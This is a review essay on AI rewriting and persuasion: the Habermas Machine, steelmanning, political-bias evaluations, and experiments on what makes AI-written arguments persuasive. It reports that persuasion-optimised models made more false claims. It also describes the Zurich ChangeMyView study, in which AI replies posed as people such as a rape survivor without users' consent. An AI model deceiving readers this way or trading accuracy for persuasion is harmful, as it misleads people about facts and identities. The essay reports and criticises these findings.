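*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, the work on the updated scoring software, reports that training one person in receptive language also made their untrained political opponent's replies more receptive. This addresses a writer's reasonable worry that a receptive reply will look weak and make the other person push harder. In two online courses, students' more receptive posts also drew more receptive comments. The link held after the researchers allowed for the thread and for how receptive each commenter usually was, but it was then weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.06).

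Softening can keep a disagreement civil. These experiments taught people a style and let them write their own words, so any concession in their messages was their own choice.

### Statements written for a whole group

A mediator has to soften several people's arguments at once. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system for doing this, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the UK each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to select the leading drafts in a simulated election. Participants then ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms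 of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In one experiment, each group saw a statement by the system and one by a participant whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and promised a bonus for winning. The groups preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs and wrote shorter statements (105 words on average, compared with 126), but participants still endorsed the system's statements more when the researchers controlled for length. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones in 64% to 68% of cases. In another experiment, people ranked revisions based on the criticisms above revisions by a version of the system that hadn't seen them.

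To test whether the statements represented minority views fairly, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then calculated how much weight each side had in a statement. For example, if the majority's opinions averaged 0.8 on this line and the minority's averaged 0.2, the minority would have a weight of 0.3 in a statement at 0.62. On average, minorities made up 29% of a group. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so criticism moved the text towards their views.

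This measures a statement's position but not whether it includes the minority's reasons, so a vague statement could get the same result as one that fairly set out both cases. Outside raters judged the statements directly, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the system and the human mediators in including the minority's view.

Opinions did move here, unlike in the gun conversations. The majority's lead over the minority within a group grew by about 8 percentage points, but it didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further when the statements leaned further to one side. Groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from having any shared statement.

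In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did, but they reported moving closer to the group in only 30%. So in at least a third of rounds, people preferred the group's text without reporting that they had moved towards it. The system may have put their view better than they could, or they may have been willing to sign a reasonable-sounding text that didn't quite match what they thought, as some writers in other studies seem to have been. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

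Critics have focused on why people accept the statements and whether they should. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg replied in *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, object to treating everyone alike when some people have more to lose. Jungherr (2025) warns that the process loses legitimacy if people who are uncomfortable with AI stay away.

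The original paper anticipates some of this, arguing that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of their disagreement without sharing every view in it, and that any real use would need a balanced set of participants. A follow-up from the same team, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, accepts that the system's opacity could undermine its legitimacy. It also warns that the vote-predicting model may misread people who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. It suggests building fairness into the design, for example with a vote-counting rule that gives minorities more weight. Such a rule could perhaps also favour people with more at stake, but somebody would have to decide who they were.

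### When the sender's choice protects the argument

The Reddit and LLaMA experiments had no senders who could object when a rewrite went wrong. Argyle and colleagues' participants could always send their own words, which is a real safeguard, and people do use it. In a group-chat experiment by Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, many participants adopted few or none of the suggestions. But people who keep their original wording don't get the more courteous version. Someone who wants to be more courteous without changing their argument needs a suggestion that does both, and choosing among three suggestions won't help if all of them add a hedge.

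The sender also has to notice what has changed. An unwanted "you're right" is fairly easy to spot in a two-line message, but a missing "all" or an extra "might" is harder, particularly in a live chat with someone waiting for an answer. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study left most AI versions of their opinions unedited, even though no one was waiting for them. A tool could make checking much easier by leaving the sender's sentences alone and putting any courtesy in a separate sentence before them, as in the first version of the shopkeeper's reply. It could also highlight changes to hedges, quantities and negations, and let the sender object to a change, as the Habermas Machine's users criticised a draft.

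Even a careful sender may deliberately accept a weaker argument. The hedged reply is a sensible choice if the shopkeeper would rather keep the peace with a neighbour than insist on being certain. But a councillor who later reads it to learn what local businesses think of the ban will still misjudge the shopkeeper's view.

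## Steelmanned arguments: whose argument is it afterwards?

Someone who asks for a steelman wants the model to change the argument, so adding premises doesn't go beyond the request, as adding a concession would if the model had been asked to soften a reply. Problems arise when someone uses the improved argument in the debate and attributes it to whoever held the original one.

### Charity, steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test

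The principle of charity began as advice on working out what people mean. The philosopher Neil Wilson, who named it in the late 1950s, imagined someone called Charles making several statements about "Caesar". Wilson suggested that if we don't know whom Charles has in mind, we should pick the person who makes the most of those statements true. Other philosophers extended the idea to arguments, proposing that when a text has a sensible reading and a silly one, we should assume the author meant the sensible one. Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from 1973, allows for speakers who are wrong. Under this principle, interpreters should attribute to a speaker whatever they would have believed themselves in the speaker's circumstances, including understandable mistakes. Under both principles, the interpreter is trying to find out what the speaker thinks.

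The forum LessWrong, where people have argued about steelmanning for years, defines it as constructing the strongest possible version of a view. This leaves open who decides which version is strongest. *In favor of steelmanning* (Addison, 2023) argues that the steelmanner does, and compares the result to fan fiction about someone else's idea.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test in a blog post on Econlib (2011). A machine passes the original Turing test if judges can't reliably tell it from a person. In Caplan's version, you pass if you can state an opposing view so well that its holders take you for one of them. He was responding to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet that he would do better than Krugman. He would join five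 liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. If the readers were only guessing, the impostor would get about a sixth of the votes.

Language models can already do well on the original Turing test. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human in 73% of games when it was told to play a persona. But doing well on that test doesn't mean a model could convince libertarians that it is one of them.

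### A stronger argument its owner would reject

Suppose a vegetarian writes (this example is invented too):

> It is wrong to kill animals for food when we could eat something else. They want to go on living, just as we do. So we should stop eating meat.

Someone who doesn't think animals' lives matter much asks for the strongest version, and gets this:

> Raising animals for meat takes far more land than growing crops, and it causes much of farming's greenhouse gas emissions. People who can easily eat less meat should therefore do so.

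The restater would consider this an improvement because the new argument relies on things people can measure and requires less of the reader. But if farmers learned to raise cattle without the emissions or the extra land, the environmental argument would fail and the original objection to killing animals would be unaffected. The two arguments can even lead to opposite choices. Beef causes far more emissions per kilo than chicken, so a reader who accepts the environmental argument might switch from beef to chicken. Because one cow yields as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, that switch would cause many more of the deaths the vegetarian objected to.

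A restater trying to pass Caplan's test would have kept the animals' wish to live and tried to show why it matters, perhaps by asking whether a taste for dog meat would be a good enough reason to kill a dog. Plenty of vegetarians argue this way. The restater could find the argument unconvincing and still pass, because the test only requires stating the view.

### Is steelmanning normal or niche?

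Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) argues against routine steelmanning. Bensinger thinks people who disagree should mostly try to learn about the subject, look for the points that would change someone's mind, and try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test. To pass, they have to describe the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, but they don't have to imitate their jargon. What a person believes is a factual question, so replacing their belief with a more plausible one gives the wrong answer and makes the original mistake harder to notice. He would drop the word "charity" because people use it for both friendliness and accuracy, and confuse the two.

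Bensinger quotes two objections to steelmanning. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, said that if someone has no good argument, it is false to pretend they do, and that people who want to look for a better one should leave that person out of it. He does allow telling someone openly that you reject their reason but accept their conclusion for a different one, and asking whether that is enough to move on. They may say no because they need the original reason later. For example, a vegetarian concerned about animal suffering wouldn't be satisfied by an agreement to give up meat for the climate's sake if the next topic were experiments on mice.

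Zack Davis replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) that Bensinger has it backwards. Davis usually wants to know about the world, and cares about other people's beliefs mainly as a source of information about it. Davis couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and sees no need to learn how. Davis also argues that critics shouldn't have to pass such a test before they speak, since that would make it harder for people to learn of their own errors. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, rebutting the faulty one teaches nobody anything. Programmers routinely make such repairs when they accept a colleague's suggestion with a few changes. Davis grants that some people make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and would prescribe the test for them.

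In the discussion below *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad*, a commenter describes an argument that steelmanning could have shortened. The commenter had spent more than an hour defending a view of free will against someone more religious, who finally said that the view had to be right in some sense, since people have free will even though God knows the future. The religious person had mostly disliked the wording. If they had restated the view earlier in terms that made sense to them, the two could have moved on to their real disagreements. The commenter also thinks philosophers should steelman the papers they criticise, because if the published argument is bad but a similar one is good, readers who care about the conclusion need to hear about the good one.

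A comment on Davis's post suggests that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people, and this distinction settles most of the dispute. You want the best arguments on each side, whoever thought of them, when you are deciding whether eating meat is wrong, but if you are trying to find out what vegetarians think, you need a description they would recognise.

Each side underrates a problem with its own method. A steelmanner who deletes the most important premise gets no warning like the program failure that often follows when a programmer breaks a colleague's code while trying to improve it, and people tend to delete the premises they don't understand. Addison advises treating someone's dislike of your steelman as a sign that you may have more to learn from them, which is sensible but requires that person to be there. So even people who care only about the question have a reason to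 understand the original argument first. Caplan's test rewards sounding like a member of the group, but a statement that any vegetarian might have written can still misrepresent what a particular vegetarian believes.

### Restating a public figure or a movement

When a model tells its user what a senator or a protest movement argues, it makes a claim about them that can be false. They are rarely present to correct it, and the user may rely on it to decide how to vote or whom to trust. Bensinger's standard should apply to these claims. For a public figure, the model should also check the restatement against that person's own words, since it isn't enough for the restatement to sound like a typical member of their party.

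Movements are harder because their members disagree. Some vegetarians care mainly about the climate, so a fair account would give both reasons and say who holds which. The model can then add a stronger argument, as long as it presents it as its own suggestion. If the user asks only for the best case for giving up meat, the model can use any good arguments without attributing them to anyone.

### Three ways to misrepresent the holders

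A steelman can include a premise that people who hold the view reject. If a model supported an argument for vegetarianism by adding that God put animals in our care, the argument would commit atheist vegetarians to a claim they think is false. Critics could then attack their position by attacking the theology. This mistake is hard to spot for anyone who doesn't hold the view, though it is easy for those who do.

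A steelmanned version can also reach a weaker conclusion that is easier to defend. "Stop eating meat" became "eat less meat if you easily can", which hardly anyone would dispute. Readers may come away thinking the two sides nearly agree. One sign of this mistake is that an objection to the original no longer applies. For example, "What if the animal lived well and died painlessly?" seriously challenges the vegetarian's argument but is irrelevant to an argument about emissions.

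A steelman can *credit a strong argument to people who never made it*, even if they would accept all its premises and its conclusion. Scott Aikin and John Casey call this the iron man in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). In one of their examples, a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising taxes. Cantor wrongly denied that Reagan had ever raised them. A blogger defended him by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim that taxes fell overall is much easier to defend than Cantor's, but Cantor hadn't made it. Crediting him with it made Stahl's accurate correction look like an attack on a straw man.

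Aikin and Casey don't object to every iron man. In another of their examples, a student says that a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls seems impossible, because people who knew nothing about themselves couldn't know what would interest them. The professor replies that the student is suggesting Rawls ignores how our social relations make us who we are. The student probably didn't mean that, but learns to make a better point and is there to disagree. A supporter who asks a model for the strongest version of a politician's blunder is in the blogger's position, and can get the defence in seconds.

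### Rewriting for the other side

El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT and a small Llama 2 model rewrite arguments from the website debate.org to persuade liberal or conservative readers. They chose arguments by people with a different ideology from those readers, who had disagreed with the writer before the debate and still did afterwards. In the fullest prompt, the researchers told the models to change only the style and keep the content and stance.

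The paper illustrates the task with an argument against abortion. The writer said "u are taking away an unborns life", and the version for liberals says abortion "involves the termination of a potential life". Many opponents of abortion would reject this premise because they believe the life is already an actual one. Both versions tell pregnant women to have the baby, but the rewrite changes the writer's "give it up" to "consider adoption".

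Three liberals and two conservatives compared 100 of the original arguments with their rewrites, each group judging the 50 meant for its own side. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 and how often they preferred each version.

| Readers and version | Effectiveness | Clarity | Consistency with the original | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives: original | 2.20 | 2.31 | – | 3% |
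| Conservatives: Llama 2 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.66 | 58% |
| Conservatives: ChatGPT | 3.36 | 3.43 | 3.38 | 39% |
| Liberals: original | 2.49 | 2.79 | – | 8% |
| Liberals: Llama 2 | 3.32 | 3.53 | 2.97 | 42% |
| Liberals: ChatGPT | 3.51 | 3.68 | 3.80 | 50% |

The rewrites gained about as much in clarity as in effectiveness, so much of the improvement may come from fixing spelling and grammar. They were supposed to keep the original content, but their consistency scores are mediocre, although the liberals hardly agreed with one another on those scores (kappa was 0.16). El Baff and colleagues also report that the models naturally improve arguments for liberals, based on software that predicted whether an argument would persuade each group. That finding is shaky because the software wasn't very accurate and the two conservatives clearly preferred the rewrites too.

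All five judges belonged to the arguments' intended audience. Nobody asked opponents of abortion whether they would still endorse the new version, and a liberal might find "a potential life" more persuasive because it concedes the point in dispute.

Both models are now very old, but more recent work also gives reason to doubt that a persuasive steelman is a strong one. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) had people and models hold informal debates, then tested how well the models understood them. The models argued coherently and changed the minds of participants and audiences, but they couldn't show that they understood how good an argument was or whether a claim had supporting premises.

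Steelmanning depends on these judgements. The restater has to find the weak premise, replace it with a better one and make sure that the new premise supports the conclusion. A model that is bad at this could still write something convincing, and its user might take that as proof of a strong argument. But a model might also build good arguments without being able to answer questions about them, just as people who speak grammatically often can't explain the rules of grammar. The debates had one safeguard, since people became more critical of an argument when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. A steelman that someone publishes under their own name wouldn't prompt that suspicion.

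### Who should grade the restatement?

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that its model should be able to pass Caplan's test by describing each side's views in ways that side "would recognize and support". The evaluation in the same post checks something easier, whether a model's answers to opposite sides are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, but for opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Some of the models had standing instructions from their developers and others had none, so the small differences mean little.

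GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the company's model on 92% of the individual pairs it checked, which eases the concern about that model grading its own work. Human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85% agreement. The bigger limitation is that the score measures equal treatment, so two equally detailed essays could get full marks even if both were equally far from what each side believes.

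Anthropic also recorded how often the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The highest rate was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1. Such acknowledgments help someone who is trying to make up their mind. But committed advocates often leave out the other side's points, so a model that keeps including them could be easy to spot as an impostor.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions of its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst score for an older model was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The test has little bearing on steelmen, because it doesn't count covering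 only one side as a fault when the user asked for a one-sided answer.

Neither evaluation has people who hold a view judge whether the model stated it correctly. Caplan had a good reason to use liberal judges for the liberal chat room, since, as one of his readers commented, a liberal posing as a conservative would probably find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. Similarly, if a model misrepresents what conservatives think, a grader that shares the error will approve of its answers.

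Telling the grader to play a conservative may not solve this. El Baff and colleagues gave GPT-4 that role, and it consistently gave conservative answers to a 16-question political quiz. Yet it rated ChatGPT's rewrites as more effective than Llama's, while the two real conservatives rated Llama's higher. Two people can't represent all conservatives, but conservative quiz answers clearly don't guarantee that a model will judge arguments as conservatives would.

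Researchers could easily adapt Caplan's design by mixing a model's statement of a view with five written by people who hold it, then asking other people who hold the view to pick out the model's. These judges should also mark any sentence they wouldn't endorse, since the vote could miss a single bad premise. The model would pass if it got about a sixth of the votes. Getting far fewer wouldn't necessarily be better, because the model might have written the most typical version of the view, making real people's odd reasons look fake by comparison. Those odd reasons could become rarer if many people who hold the view start getting their arguments from the same few models.

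## Randomised experiments: what makes AI-written arguments persuasive

Randomised experiments can test what persuades people more directly than observing debates can. But in nearly all of them, researchers gave a model a position and had it write the case from scratch, so there was no original argument to lose. These experiments therefore don't measure how much more persuasive a rewrite is than its draft. They do show what persuades people, and so what a model is likely to add to a draft when someone instructs or trains it to persuade.

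### Persuading with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these experiments. It had 76,977 British participants, and 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with the final ratings of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, theirs were on average 9.4 points closer to the model's side. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

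Most rewrites end up as a post or an essay, so studies in which people only read a 200-word message are a better guide to their effect than studies of conversations. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than messages by the same models, which implies that the messages moved readers by about 7 points.

The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The most persuasive instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than that plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experience. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more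 claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

This doesn't prove that the claims made the arguments more persuasive. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or write more. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was also very uncertain (0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99), because there were only eight instructions to compare.

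Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts more directly. Their models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and moved voters more than video advertisements typically do. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, reports that the effect shrank substantially when the models made no factual claims. A referee of an early draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, had objected that observing which strategies the models used gave only correlations, and this result partly answers that objection. The test is still imperfect, because a model that can't use facts has to argue in some other way and may do it badly.

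Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or Grok 4 and may have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly. But GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, raising the share of people who took its side by 12.7 percentage points instead of 17.1. After a second experiment, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers concluded that the instruction makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive.

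In the first experiment, all four models were more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, the models raised support by 20.3 points on average and the video by 13.5. The comparison slightly favours the models because the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words, which take much longer to read than the video takes to watch.

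This raises the same problem for an AI rewriting someone's argument as the links and new points in winning replies on ChangeMyView. Adding findings about exam results or road accidents might make the argument for later school hours more persuasive, but any objection to those findings would then count against the author, who may never have heard of the research.

### Tailoring the same argument

A rewriter that cannot add facts without changing the content can still adapt the presentation to the reader, but this seems to make little difference to persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising the models' arguments, using people's existing views and, in some cases, details such as their age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point.

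*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) is perhaps the closest thing to a test of restyling. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on controversial topics in schools. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to their background and opinions, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model. In these conversations, the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out people's own reasons for changing.

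Most of the approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. The researchers also had a model summarise each text's main argument in one sentence. The summaries were much the same across the four approaches, even though the full texts differed. This suggests that presenting the same argument in different ways has little effect on its persuasiveness, at least within the range they tried. However, a one-sentence summary leaves out most premises, so the texts may have differed in more than presentation. The experiments were also designed to detect differences of about 2 points, so they could have missed smaller gains from tailoring.

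Motivational interviewing was the least effective approach and had no clear effect on views about immigration. It was also the only approach in which the model supplied no new information or arguments, which fits the evidence on facts. The finding that conversation adds nothing is harder to reconcile with the large advantage it had in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Conversation may help mainly by giving the model room for more claims, and the model may have used that room less well in the American experiments.

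Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, compared messages written by models with messages written by ordinary people. Across three experiments in late 2022, 4,829 Americans read a persuasive message or a neutral one. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for the policies by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. For a smoking ban, the models' messages raised support by 3.6 points and the human messages by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference between model and human messages was statistically significant. Another group saw whichever of five model messages an earlier participant had picked, much as a user might pick one of several rewrites. These messages did about a point better than unselected ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

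About 94% of the people who read a model's message on assault weapons thought a human wrote it. Readers still found the models' messages more logical, better informed, less angry and less reliant on stories than the human ones. The models' messages were more persuasive when readers saw the author as logical and factual, while the human messages were more persuasive when readers saw the author as unique and original. These are correlations, but they suggest that rewriting a personal draft in the models' usual style could replace the writer's own story, and the originality that made it persuasive, with logic and facts that persuade about equally well.

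Those models are now very old, and newer ones can probably write more persuasively than most human writers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with human experts.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Models that use more facts to persuade also get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims. The last row compares an instruction to fabricate with the ordinary instruction to use facts.

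| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o, −10 and −14 for GPT-4.5 in two studies |
| Having a reward model pick the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people (Llama models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
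| Replacing GPT-4o of August 2024 with the version of March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the largest Llama model to make up information | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such a system would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation and get about 30% of them wrong, which is six or seven false claims. In the average condition, there were 5.6 checkable claims per conversation and 16% were wrong, which is about one false claim.

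A rewriter that adds only a few facts to a draft could still introduce an error that the author has to answer for. Suppose it adds five claims, each with a 16% chance of being inaccurate. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. At an error rate of 30%, that chance is 83%.

Being false doesn't seem to make a claim more persuasive. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and across all conditions inaccurate claims had no detectable effect beyond adding to the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that makes many claims may run out of accurate ones. If so, a tool limited to sources the writer had checked might keep much of the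 persuasive effect without the errors, though none of these studies tested this. Such a tool would still add premises that weren't the author's.

The errors may also be more common on one side. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries in Lin and colleagues' study, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The models did so even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. If the same is true of rewriting, two opponents who make the same request could get drafts with different numbers of errors.

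### Changing minds and collecting signatures

People who ask for a more persuasive text often want readers to do something, such as sign a petition. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that the text that best changes opinions may not be the one that best gets people to act. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talked with British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants then had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

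In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, conversations about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with unrelated conversations. But the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

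Their results on facts make the difference between changing opinions and getting signatures more convincing. In the first experiment, the instruction to give information nearly tripled the effect on opinions, from 0.07 to 0.20 standard deviations, but didn't increase the effect on signatures. In the second, it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, which included getting people to plan when and how they would act and warning them that they might regret doing nothing. Changes of opinion came mainly from people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

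So how a persuasive rewrite changes an argument depends on what the user wants from readers. Adding premises can help win agreement, but if the user wants signatures, the model can leave the reasons as they are and add a push to act. In the imagined post about AI in education, this changes the conclusion from "this is worth supporting" to "you should do something about it now". Both studies paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort, so they are weaker evidence about harder things like changing how someone votes.

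### The writer's own opinion

A model can also persuade the person writing with it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, their own views had moved the same way.

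That assistant used GPT-3, but newer experiments have found the same effect on more divisive subjects. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, tested 2,582 people in two experiments on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. Writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle News' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

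Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that users come to believe the biased views because they effectively write them themselves. That explanation is incomplete if people who rejected the suggestions also shifted their views. But the suggestions had a stronger effect than showing people arguments written in advance, so encountering them while writing seems to matter. Perhaps people are more open to an idea while they are still working out what to say.

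If that is right, a writer with a finished draft should be harder to persuade. Also, unlike these assistants, a model asked for a rewrite usually hasn't been told to take a side. *Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of an opinionated assistant, calls this design an extreme case but points out that even a seemingly neutral assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest. A full rewrite also shows the writer far more of the model's words than a suggested sentence fragment does. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced writers' opinions most. In Argyle and colleagues' conversations about guns, suggested messages didn't change views on gun policy, but those suggestions changed the tone and didn't favour either side.

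If a rewrite can change its author's mind in this way, the author's signature is even weaker evidence that the rewrite is faithful. Asking writers to record their position and confidence before they see the rewrite would give them something to compare it with.

### Labels that say AI wrote it

One proposed safeguard is to tell readers when AI has written a text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. GPT-4o wrote messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

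Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Messages with the AI label raised support by 0.1 points more than those with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than those credited to a human expert (−2.9 to 0.8). The intervals rule out a large penalty for the AI label, but compared with no label, it could still have reduced the total effect by up to a sixth. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label described the model as an expert, and a plain "written by AI" might impress people less.

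Readers seem to care about bias. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of misconceptions about economic policy. It was less persuasive when people had first seen messages attacking it as politically biased. A label that only names the author doesn't give readers this reason to doubt the argument.

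A label on a rewrite would serve a different purpose. Readers of the minimum-wage argument need to know whether the rewrite dropped "probably", and they can't learn that from the label "edited with AI", which would appear whether the AI had corrected two commas or reversed a premise. A link to the original draft would be more useful, if the author were willing to share it.

### The experiment ChangeMyView didn't know about

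Over several months, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies on the forum ChangeMyView from accounts that looked like ordinary users. Some replies falsely claimed to come from people such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed personal details such as the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the replies won deltas, which users award when a reply changes their view, at three to six times the rate of human users. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. It could have been a rare test outside paid surveys, on people defending opinions they had chosen to post, but the researchers decided not to publish the study amid widespread anger that they had experimented on people without consent.

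The reported figure is unreliable. No published paper gives the full methods and data for others to check. The human comparison came from ordinary commenters, who often arrive late, when deltas are harder to win. A poster might also give a delta for an invented story of surviving rape, either out of sympathy or because the experience seemed to be evidence.

### Comparing models with organised deliberation

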